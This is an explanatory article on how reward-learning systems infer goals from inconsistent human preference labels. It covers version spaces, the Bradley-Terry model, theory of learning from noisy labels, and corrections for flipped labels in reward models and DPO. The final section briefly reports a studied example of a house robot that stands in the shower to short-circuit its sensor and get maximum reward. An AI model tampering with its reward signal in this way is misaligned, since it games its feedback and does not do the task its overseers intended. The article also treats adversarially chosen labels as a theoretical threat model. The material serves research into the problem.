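# When inconsistent human feedback fits no goal, or every goal

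## How a learner infers a goal from human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's behaviour and judgements to estimate what they want. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or response by how good it is. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write this rule themselves. For example, nobody has a formula for a good news summary, but most people can look at two summaries and pick the better one.

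People contradict themselves and one another. If a learner treats every judgement as correct, there may be no reward function that agrees with all of them. If it treats any judgement as a possible mistake, every reward function fits, including absurd ones. Working systems fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on assumptions that did not come from the feedback. With those assumptions, the learner sometimes recovers the goal people had in mind and sometimes arrives at one that nobody chose.

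### From judgements to a trained system

The older approach starts from demonstrations, which are records of a person carrying out the task. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell set out three methods for inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a function that gives every outcome zero explains any behaviour, since no other behaviour could have earned more.

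Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies, whose behaviour a person can judge but can hardly control, and uses comparisons instead. A preference label records that an annotator, a person paid or asked to judge, chose one of two responses or behaviours over the other. The study's annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and typically picked the better clip within three to five seconds. A neural network kept adjusting its reward estimates to fit all the comparisons so far, while the system trained to maximise the estimated reward, producing new clips to compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The annotators judged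 less than 1% of what the system did, and the network estimated the reward for the rest.

Language models learn from preference labels in much the same way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that could previously only continue a text to answer questions. They then collect preference labels on pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a network that estimates the reward function. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them without any input from annotators, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The method is now one of several stages in training a language model, and Lambert sees its influence mostly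 in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify.

A label records very little of what the annotator thought. Lambert notes that some early work on language models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, then reduced each rating to a binary choice before training. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as incomparable, then discarded those pairs. The format can also hide contradictions. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine. Pairs from a single ranking always agree with one another, so they can't show whether the annotator would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A if asked about each pair separately.

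*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists AI feedback and automatic checkers as sources of labels other than people. Lambert reports that the leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Ruling candidates out

If every label is correct, a learner can rule out any goal that conflicts with a label. Mitchell (1977) developed this idea in *Version Spaces* as a way to learn general rules from examples, and discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. His method kept every rule that agreed with the examples so far and dropped a rule as soon as a new example conflicted with it. The remaining rules make up the version space. In reward learning, the version space is the set of candidate reward functions that the feedback has not ruled out.

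The version space is the set of reward functions consistent with all the feedback so far. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls it the feasible set and constructs it by intersecting the sets of reward functions that each piece of feedback allows. A label that ranks one behaviour above another allows every reward function under which the first earns at least as much as the second. A demonstration by a perfect expert allows every reward function under which no other behaviour would have earned more. Further feedback can therefore shrink the version space but never enlarge it.

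Three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, are enough to show how well this works and how it fails. If only their order matters and there are no ties, there are six candidate rankings, written best first: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. An annotator prefers A to B, which leaves ABC, ACB and CAB. The annotator then prefers B to C, which leaves only ABC, so two labels have identified a single goal. But when the annotator compares the remaining pair, they prefer C to A. That rules out ABC and leaves the version space empty.

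The three labels form a preference cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward function can fit all three if each label means "better". If a label means only "at least as good", a reward function that scores the three responses equally fits them all, but it gives the system no basis for choosing among them.

An annotator whose labels conflict presumably still wants something, so the learner has to allow for mistakes. An error allowance is the number or share of labels that a candidate goal may contradict and still count as compatible. *K-Version-Space Multi-Class Classification Based on K-Consistency Tests* describes a formal version from concept learning, the k-version space, which holds every hypothesis consistent with all but k of the examples.

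| Ranking, best first | Labels it contradicts | Smallest allowance that admits it |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | C over A | 1 |
| BCA | A over B | 1 |
| CAB | B over C | 1 |
| ACB | B over C, C over A | 2 |
| BAC | A over B, C over A | 2 |
| CBA | A over B, B over C | 2 |

With no errors allowed, no ranking fits the labels. With one allowed, three rankings fit, and each puts a different response first, so the learner still cannot tell which response is best. With two allowed, all six fit, so the labels rule out nothing. The labels are the same in all three cases, so only the error allowance changes the size of the version space.

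More labels of the same kind would not help. Suppose annotators supply 300 labels, 100 for each step of the cycle. No ranking fits if the allowance is below 100, the same three rankings fit if it is from 100 to 199, and every ranking fits if it is 200 or more.

Lazzati and Metelli also include the case of an expert whose demonstration may fall short of the best possible total reward by up to some amount t. If t is 0, a reward function qualifies only if the demonstration is optimal under it. If t is as large as the most reward anyone could earn, every reward function qualifies, whatever the expert did.

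Hirsh, in *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, measured how far off mistakes were instead of counting them. He kept rules that missed some of the data by a small amount, assuming that a slight change to the description of a bad example would turn it into a good one. A learner that applied this approach to preferences would tolerate an annotator picking the slightly worse of two good answers, but not picking gibberish over a good answer. The usual way of training reward models is based on a similar intuition.

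### From fitting to likelihood

An error model is the learner's assumption about how feedback can depart from what the person wants. A fixed allowance is a crude error model. The standard one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better response wins more often the larger the gap in reward. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

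If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 2, and the formula gives an 88% chance that the annotator picks A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the chances, because the formula uses only the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

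To train a reward model, developers search for the rewards that make the actual labels as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each label. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a label in favour of A adds a penalty of 0.13 and a label in favour of B adds 2.13. Because even the larger penalty is finite, no label rules out a candidate goal. Candidates are compared by how probable they make the labels, rather than by whether they fit every one.

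If A, B and C in the cycle have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of seeing all three labels is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. Reversing the rewards to 0, 1 and 2 gives a candidate that contradicts two labels instead of one, so an allowance of one contradiction would have excluded it. But its likelihood is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also about 6.4%. The two likelihoods are exactly equal because, for a fixed set of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends on the labels only through the number of times each response wins, and in the cycle every response wins once.

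The best fit gives the three responses equal rewards, which makes each label 50% likely and the whole set 12.5% likely. The model therefore gives a tie as its answer, whereas the strict version space had no answer. It would give the same answer for an annotator who found the three responses equally good and picked at random.

A different error model changes the likelihoods even when the feedback stays the same. Under the plain formula, a mistake becomes almost impossible once the reward gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that real people keep making errors at some steady rate, so they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Even the most lopsided comparison then comes out the expected way only 95% of the time. Under that assumption, the 2, 1, 0 candidate has a likelihood of 7.9% and its reverse 7.2%, whereas the plain formula gave them the same likelihood.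 The equal-reward candidate still has the highest likelihood, at 12.5%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, good for the kinds of response that annotators have actually compared. For other kinds, the data don't determine the reward. The textbook says explicitly that the model makes no claim that human values are "literally scalar or logistic", so using it doesn't require believing that a person has a number in mind for every response.

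### What settles the rest

A learner has to produce a single reward model even when several fit the data equally well. Whatever makes it favour one over the others is its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins start from Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw. Without it, a learner could not score a response it had never seen, because the labels on old responses are compatible with any score for a new one.

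A person might label response A as better than response B when A is correct, polite and twice as long. A reward function that rewards correctness fits this label, and so does one that rewards politeness or length. The three would score a new response differently if it were long and wrong. The label doesn't determine which of them the learner infers, so the result depends on the network's design, its initial weights and how training went. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, meaning those that fit the feedback, and treat it as the true one.

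The bias matters even for a single pair of responses. If three of four annotators prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model's best gap between the two responses' rewards is ln 3, or about 1.1. If all four prefer A, there is no best gap, because a larger one always makes the labels more likely. Training has to stop somewhere, so the size of the final gap depends as much on how training is limited as on the four annotators. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in the network. Lambert says the most common practice for language models is to train the reward model for a single pass through the data, to keep it from fitting the data too closely.

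The error model determines which goals remain candidates, and the learner uses its inductive bias to choose among them. The more errors the learner allows for in the feedback, the more candidates remain, and the more its final choice depends on the bias.

### Where contradictions come from

All the calculations so far leave out what caused the cycle, but the right response depends on that cause.

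The simplest cause of inconsistent feedback is a slip, where the annotator misread a response or hit the wrong key and would correct the label if asked again. The 10% rule is meant for slips, and more labels do help against them. Suppose annotators compare each pair 100 times, and A beats B in 90, B beats C in 85 and A beats C in 80. The ranking ABC contradicts 45 of the 300 labels, and the next-best ranking, ACB, contradicts 115. Any allowance from 45 to 114 contradicted labels leaves ABC as the only ranking in the version space. The allowance still matters, but the learner can be quite wrong about it and still get the same answer. Theorists have proved results of this kind for learners that face a limited share of wrong labels.

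Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction. Lambert's examples include annotators who favour longer responses, give undue weight to the opening words, or prefer answers that flatter the user and agree with the user's beliefs. If C beats A only because C is longer, asking another hundred people with the same bias will produce another hundred wrong labels. A strong enough bias produces no contradictions. If length decided every comparison, the labels would be perfectly consistent, and a learner with zero allowance would find a reward function that fits them all but rewards padding. Lambert points out that developers can measure and correct for length and formatting. Flattery is harder to correct because it reflects a human tendency that labelling instructions seldom cover.

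One person's judgement can also change. An annotator may enjoy a detailed answer at the start of the day and find the same answer tiresome after two hundred comparisons. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts people's preferences as an open question, and notes that reward models generally treat each label as independent of those before it. The screen layout and the number of options can also alter the choice. In these cases, each label was accurate when the annotator gave it. A learner that treats the earlier labels as mistakes is implicitly counting only the annotator's later preferences.

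Finally, the labels may come from different people. Three annotators might each have a consistent ranking: ABC for the first, BCA for the second and CAB for the third. The first compares A with B and picks A, the second compares B with C and picks B, and the third compares C with A and picks C. Their answers form the cycle, although nobody made a mistake, changed their mind or was swayed by a long answer. If all three had judged every pair, the majority votes would have formed the same cycle. A learner that assumes the labels come from one person must count at least one of them as an error. If it allows exactly one error, it keeps the three annotators' own rankings as candidates, and its inductive bias then determines which annotator's goal the system will pursue.

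## Learning a reward when a limited share of labels is wrong

Random mistakes are the easiest contradictions for a learner to handle. If fewer than half the labels are wrong and the mistakes are random, then with enough labels the intended goal will contradict fewer of them than any clearly worse candidate does. The learner can therefore identify that goal without knowing which labels were wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved this in *Learning From Noisy Examples* and calculated how many labels are enough.

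The theorem is about learning a yes-or-no rule from examples. In the paper's illustration, a customs official learns to spot smugglers by searching every traveller. Occasionally the official labels a traveller wrongly, either by missing a hidden stash or by catching an innocent person because someone else put contraband in their luggage. In reward learning, each example is a pair of responses, and the question is whether the first is better. A reward function determines the answer for every pair, so it gives a yes-or-no rule and the theorem applies.

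### Picking the candidate with the fewest disagreements

Suppose the learner has N candidate reward functions, one of which is exactly right. Pairs of responses are drawn at random, and each label independently has probability η of reversing the annotator's preference. Angluin and Laird's learner counts the labels that each candidate contradicts and picks the candidate with the lowest count.

A candidate can contradict a label for two reasons: it ranks the pair wrongly and the label is right, or it ranks the pair correctly and the label is wrong. If it ranks a share d of all pairs wrongly, the share of labels it contradicts is, on average,

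$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true goal has d = 0, so it contradicts only the wrong labels, which are a share η of the total. If η is below one half, every candidate that misranks some pairs contradicts more. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong, the true goal contradicts 20% of all labels, and a candidate that misranks 10% of all pairs contradicts 26%. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random flips don't change the order of the candidates from best to worst, even if none of them is exactly right.

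These are averages, and in a small sample a bad candidate can come out ahead by luck. Let ε be the share of misranked pairs at which a candidate becomes unacceptable. The true goal and an unacceptable candidate then differ in their disagreement rates by at least ε(1−2η). The learner is safe if it has measured every candidate's rate to within half of that gap. The number of labels this takes grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. If δ is the chance of failure that the learner will accept, it is enough to have

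$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels. The table works this out for 1,000 candidates, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05.

| Share of labels flipped | Labels the true goal contradicts | Labels contradicted by a candidate that misranks 10% of pairs | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 99 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 5,900 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 53,000 |
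| 45% | 45% | 46% | 212,000 |
| 49% | 49% | 49.2% | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number |

The first row uses the usual formula for perfect labels, (1/ε) ln(N/δ), which gives a much smaller number because a single contradiction then rules out a candidate. Part of the jump to 5,900 comes from the proof method rather than the noise, since the formula for noisy labels still gives about 2,100 when η is zero. Angluin and Laird mention a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and *Noise in Classification* (2020) reports the same improvement for random flips.

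When the error rate is 50%, the labels are random, so every candidate goal contradicts about half of them and collecting more labels doesn't help tell the goals apart. Above 50%, the labels carry information again, but the goal that fits them best is the exact reverse of the true one. A learner that didn't know the error rate was above 50% would learn to prefer whatever the annotator disliked.

The number of candidates, N, affects the requirement much less than the error rate does. With 20% of labels wrong, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the requirement only from 5,900 to about 9,700, because N appears inside a logarithm. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, and for such cases Diochnos replaces the logarithm with a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is.

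The theorem gives a sufficient number of labels, but not a method for finding the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of them. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is NP-complete even for very simple rules, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Developers of reward models avoid the problem by minimising a smooth penalty instead of the number of disagreements, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their training ends at the right candidate.

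### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The learner needs a value for η, or at least an upper bound below 50%. Angluin and Laird showed how to get this bound from the labels themselves. The learner guesses that η is at most 25%, then 37.5%, then 43.75%, halving the distance to 50% each time. In each round, it collects fresh labels and finds the lowest rate at which any candidate disagrees with them. It stops when that rate is safely below the current guess.

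If the true rate is 20%, the best candidate will contradict about 20% of the labels. That is too high for the first round, which requires a rate under 12.5%, but low enough for the second, which requires one under 31.25%. The learner therefore stops at the second round, with a ceiling of 37.5%. In Diochnos's version of the procedure, the two rounds take about 1,900 labels for the 1,000 candidates in the table. The learner must then use 37.5% instead of 20% in the main formula, which raises the requirement from 5,900 labels to about 34,000.

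The procedure also depends on one of the candidates being exactly right. A perfect candidate disagrees with 10% of the labels when 10% of them are flipped, as does a candidate that misranks a tenth of all pairs when the labels are perfect. If the true goal might be missing from the list, the learner can't determine whether the disagreement comes from wrong labels or wrong candidates.

### Errors that gather in one place

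The theorem assumes that labels are equally likely to be flipped for every pair, but annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Diochnos describes a weaker condition, Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary between pairs but must stay below a fixed limit that is less than one half. The true goal still has the fewest disagreements with the labels on average under this condition. For example, if annotators mislabel one pair 30% of the time, a candidate that ranks it correctly contradicts 30% of its labels, compared with 70% for one that ranks it wrongly. Errors under the Bradley-Terry model nearly meet this condition, but their rate can get arbitrarily close to one half for near ties.

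An average error rate below one half is not enough. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample that translates easily into comparisons. Suppose one kind of comparison makes up 10% of the data, and annotators get it wrong 60% of the time and the rest wrong 48% of the time. The true goal then contradicts 49.2% of all labels. A candidate that reverses every comparison of the first kind and otherwise agrees with the true goal contradicts only 47.2%. The learner will pick this candidate, and more labels will make it more confident in the wrong choice. Annotators would produce this pattern if they usually chose a longer but worse answer in one kind of comparison.

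Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case. In their model, each example has probability η of coming from an adversary, who chooses both the example and its label. The adversary knows the true goal and sees everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1+ε) or more. For an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 9%. When labels are instead flipped at random, no such limit applies at flip rates below 50%.

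Diochnos's version of the proof needs only two comparisons. Suppose the first makes up 90% of the honest data and the second 10%, and two candidates agree about the first and disagree about the second. On each of its turns, the adversary submits the second comparison with the wrong label. If it gets one turn in eleven, its wrong labels make up 1/11 of the data. The correct labels for the same comparison make up 10% of the remaining 10/11, which is also 1/11. The data therefore look the same whichever candidate is true, so collecting more data can't show which one is.

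The adversary does damage by concentrating the errors. Diochnos shows that if the adversary can only choose whether to flip labels selected by a coin toss, the learner needs no more labels than it would with random flips. A limit on the share of wrong labels is therefore useful only together with an assumption about where the errors fall. This matters even without an adversary, because annotators can concentrate their errors without malice. If a tenth of comparisons depend on a technical point and annotators get half of those wrong, only 5% of all labels are wrong. Yet the labels contain no information about how to rank that tenth, and nobody could tell this from the low overall error rate.

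### Cutting away reward functions by vote

Angluin and Laird's learner chooses a hypothesis only after all the labels are in. A learner can also apply an error allowance to its version space as labels arrive. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots, with neural networks as the candidate reward functions.

Each candidate is one setting of the network's weights, and it gives every short stretch of robot behaviour a total reward. A label marks one stretch as preferred to another, which rules out the candidates that give the preferred stretch less reward. Labels come in batches, usually of ten, and the strict version of the method keeps only the candidates that agree with every label in the batch. It then filters the remaining candidates with the next batch.

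To avoid wasting labels, the learner keeps a sample of 16 candidate networks from the current space and sends a pair to the annotator only if more than a quarter of them rank it each way. Either answer will then remove some candidates.

In the strict version, a single false label permanently eliminates the true reward function, because that label's cut excludes it and later cuts only shrink the space. Xie and colleagues state this as Lemma 5.1. The learner may not detect the error, because the space can still contain many candidates that agree with the false label.

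Their remedy is to count votes. A candidate gets one vote for each label in the batch that it agrees with. The learner sets an error allowance γ, the largest share of labels in a batch that it thinks could be false. In a batch of n labels, it keeps every candidate θ whose vote count V satisfies

$$V(\theta) \geq \lfloor (1-\gamma)\,n \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the allowance is large enough, the true reward function always survives, because it agrees with every correct label and there are at least that many correct labels in the batch. That is the whole proof of Lemma 5.2. It makes no assumption about which labels are false, so it would hold even if an adversary had chosen them.

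Xie and colleagues illustrate this with three labels, the third of which is false. The strict rule requires three votes, so it eliminates the true reward function, which gets only two. If one third of the labels are allowed to be wrong, two votes are enough and the true reward function remains. Other candidates also remain, including some that agree with the false label and contradict a correct one, and the learner needs further batches to remove them.

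If the three labels form the A, B, C cycle from the introduction, a γ of 0 empties the space after a single batch, and a γ of 1 never removes anything. With a γ of one third, three rankings remain, and how the learner samples networks determines which of them it acts on.

The lemma requires the allowance to be correct in every batch. Suppose each label has an independent 20% chance of being false and γ is 20%. A batch of ten will contain more than two false labels about 32% of the time, and any such batch permanently deletes the true reward function. The chance that it remains after ten batches is about 2%. A higher allowance and larger batches both help. With γ at 30%, about 12% of batches of ten break the limit, compared with under 1% of batches of a hundred.

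The true reward function also has to be in the space from the start. Xie and colleagues start from every setting of the network's weights, but no setting can represent an annotator whose preferences actually form a cycle, or two annotators who want different things. Even when the true function is in the space, the lemma guarantees only that it stays there. The learner acts on the average of its 16 sampled networks, which depend on their random starting weights and on how training moves them. The paper's upper limit on the number of labels needed applies only when every label is correct.

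### How the voting method did in tests

Xie and colleagues tested the method with a simulated annotator, a program that ranked pairs of behaviours using a known reward function. They flipped some of the labels in each batch at random. The baseline fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the labels, following an earlier method called PEBBLE. They ran each method five times per task and scored the resulting behaviour with the true reward function.

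| Task, with the score from planning on the true reward | Baseline, no false labels | Baseline, 30% false | Voting, no false labels | Voting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (148.6) | 143.3 | 42.8 | 137.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking (472.9) | 444.4 | 277.0 | 459.4 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up (210.1) | 107.0 | 69.3 | 134.7 | 106.5 |

The two methods scored similarly on the first two tasks when there were no false labels. With 30% false labels, the baseline lost 70% of its score on the pole task, while the voting method lost 19%. The differences on the pole and walking tasks are much larger than the variation between runs. The humanoid results are less clear because neither method came near the best possible score, and the voting method did slightly better with 10% false labels (148.0) than with none, which suggests that five runs were too few to measure small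 differences reliably. On harder tasks, such as a four-legged robot learning to stand on its back legs, false labels hurt both methods, though the voting method still scored higher.

The main tests favored the method because Xie and colleagues set γ to the actual share of false labels, which nobody would know in practice. They tried other values on the walking task, where 20% of labels were false. Setting γ to zero did much worse than the correct 20%, but 30% did about as well. This is encouraging, because overestimating the share of false labels seems to do little harm as long as the learner can ask for more labels. The method did need more labels when some were false. On the pole task, Xie and colleagues planned 50 batches for clean labels and 80 for labels with errors.

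The baseline was also easy to beat because it used the plain Bradley-Terry formula. A baseline with Christiano and colleagues' 10% rule would have shown how much of the advantage comes from voting and how much from expecting some mistakes.

### Flipped labels in language-model training

Most work on language models uses the same error model as Angluin and Laird, in which each label has a fixed chance of being reversed. Much of it concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the starting model was.

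Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a guarantee for DPO and several related methods. If the preferences are easy to tell apart and there are enough labels, a trained model will rank nearly all new pairs correctly for any flip rate up to a limit just short of one half. The limit gets closer to one half as the number of labels grows. If the preferences are harder to tell apart, the number of labels needed rises steeply, much as in the 1988 formula.

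The proof assumes that prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, with one answer preferred throughout the first cluster and the opposite answer throughout the second. It also assumes that training stops after a limited number of steps. Im and Li checked the clustering in Llama-3.1-8B, using sets of statements written to test a model's persona, and found that representations within each group pointed in nearly the same direction. Those statements call for a simple choice between two answers, and open-ended requests for help may not fall into two such groups.

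Other researchers change the training penalty to allow for flips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that the annotator's real preference is certain and that a share η of the labels are flipped. For a gap of Δ between the rewards of A and B, the chance of a label in favour of A becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = (1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

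Their penalty is the negative logarithm of this, apart from a constant. The error model is the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, but with an adjustable rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which is the same as a 5% chance of a flip.

The change matters most for labels to which the reward model assigns a very low probability. These labels are often wrong, yet they have the most influence on training under the ordinary penalty. The corrected penalty makes a label's influence fall toward zero as its probability falls. With η at 20%, no label can add more than about 1.6 to the total penalty, however low its probability. But a correct label also loses its influence if the model has become confident in the wrong answer, so what the model learns early in training has more effect on the final result.

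Wang and colleagues tested the correction on two public datasets, HH (preferences about an assistant's helpfulness) and TL;DR (preferences about summaries). They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels and trained reward models. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses from a language model, and GPT-5 judged whether the pick was better than the language model's default response. The table gives the percentage of wins.

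| Model and dataset | Ordinary penalty, 0% flipped | Ordinary, 40% flipped | Corrected penalty, 0% flipped | Corrected, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4 | 43.9 | 67.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 71.6 |

Even the ordinary penalty worked fairly well in three of the four cases, as the theory of random flips predicts for large datasets. In the fourth, Qwen on HH, the win rate fell below 50%, so using the reward model to choose was worse than not choosing at all. The correction helped in every case, and most in that one. Wang and colleagues note that the original labels already contain errors, so the real error rates were higher than the table shows. If 20% were wrong to begin with, flipping another 40% at random would make 44% wrong. The judge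 is also a limitation, because any bias GPT-5 shares with the annotators, such as a preference for long answers, can't be detected from the win rates.

The gains were larger for DPO. On HH with Llama, ordinary DPO fell from 85.4% to 69.8% as the flips rose from none to 40%, while the corrected version fell from 90.8% to 85.6%. Robust DPO, an older correction, came close, falling from 88.0% to 84.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that robust DPO takes the penalty for the label as given, subtracts some of the penalty for the reversed label, and divides by 1−2η, where η is the flip rate. On average this gives the penalty that clean labels would have produced. At a 20% flip rate, the two penalties have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. At 40% the weights are 3 and −2, so the correction also amplifies the chance variation in the labels. At 50% the formula divides by zero, and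 the same factor makes Angluin and Laird's requirement infinite at that rate.

Another approach, described in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), is to estimate how reliable each label is and train less on the doubtful ones. The experimenters compared each trained model with one that ordinary DPO had trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. The weighted version won between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. Undoing the flips can't fully explain this result, because the weighted version beat training on clean labels, and did so by slightly more as the flips increased. Only 26% to 51% of the weight it removed came from flipped pairs, though that was still 1.7 to 2.6 times what chance would give. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under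 Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists further variants, including one that filters out labels the model is uncertain about and one that treats wrong labels as rare outliers.

### What error rate to assume

All these corrections require an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and published figures vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, whereas Wang and colleagues cite a usual range of 20% to 40%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH and 48% in SHP. At a 48% flip rate, choosing among 1,000 candidates would take over a million labels under Angluin and Laird's formula, about three times as many as SHP contains. But the flags are only guesses,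 and the tool may also flag labels from people with unusual tastes.

Pan and colleagues do not assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Their method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and excludes a set share of the worst matches from training. This suits errors that are more common on difficult prompts. The method still assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores. If most annotators make the same mistake about a whole group of responses, the correct labels will be the outliers.

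Wang and colleagues proved that their correction still finds the right answer if the assumed flip rate is too high, provided it stays below one half, but the proof assumes that the annotator's real preference is certain. Otherwise, the choice of rate can change the learned reward. Suppose 80 out of 100 labels favour A over B. If the learner assumes no flips, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.4. If it assumes 10% flips, the best gap is ln 7, or about 1.9. If it assumes 20%, the gap grows without limit, as though everybody preferred A and the other 20 labels were all mistakes. Those labels could also come from 20 people who really prefer B. The count fits both explanations, so the assumed flip rate determines whether those people's preferences affect the learned goal.

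## Inferring what people want when their errors are unknown

To correct for wrong labels, a learner has to know something about the errors. Angluin and Laird's learner, for example, works only if fewer than half the labels are wrong. If more than half are wrong, it adopts the reverse of the true goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that knows nothing about how a person's behaviour departs from what they want. The paper proves that such a learner can't rule out any reward function, even if it can predict everything the person will do. The paper also argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, though one step of that argument is still disputed.

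### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

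The learner in their setup already has the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so watching the person for longer would add no information. The only remaining task is to work out which part of the policy comes from the reward function and which from the planner.

Suppose an annotator choosing between candid and flattering responses picks the candid one when a user asks a factual question and the flattering one when a user asks for an opinion on their own essay. Perhaps the annotator wants candour in both cases, but flattery sways them when they read about essays. Or perhaps they value candour about facts and kindness about essays, and made no mistake. A system that learned the first goal would criticise bad essays, while one that learned the second would praise them.

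Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Since this planner produces the annotator's behaviour from any reward function, the behaviour can't rule out any of them. The behaviour also reveals little about the planner, because it rules out only planners that couldn't produce it from any reward function.

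Counting the planners in the example gives the same result. If each response earns either 0 or 1 for each kind of prompt, there are 16 possible reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to every reward function, so there are 4<sup>16</sup> planners, or about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the annotator's policy. A learner that assigned every planner the same probability would therefore end with the same probabilities for the reward functions that it started with.

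The problem is much milder when the learner knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers experts who choose better actions more often, according to a known rule. Their behaviour determines the reward function except for a change called shaping, which attaches a number to each situation, adds it to the reward there and subtracts the discounted number expected for the next situation. These changes cancel out over time, so the best behaviour stays the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments let a learner transfer what it has learned to new ones, even if the reward function isn't fully identified. When the planner is unknown, more environments don't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what the person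 would do in all of them.

### How much the learner could lose

Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned goal instead of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann took their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum signal. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether to stand in the shower or do something else, such as bake cakes, because the signal for cakes might be the corrupt one.

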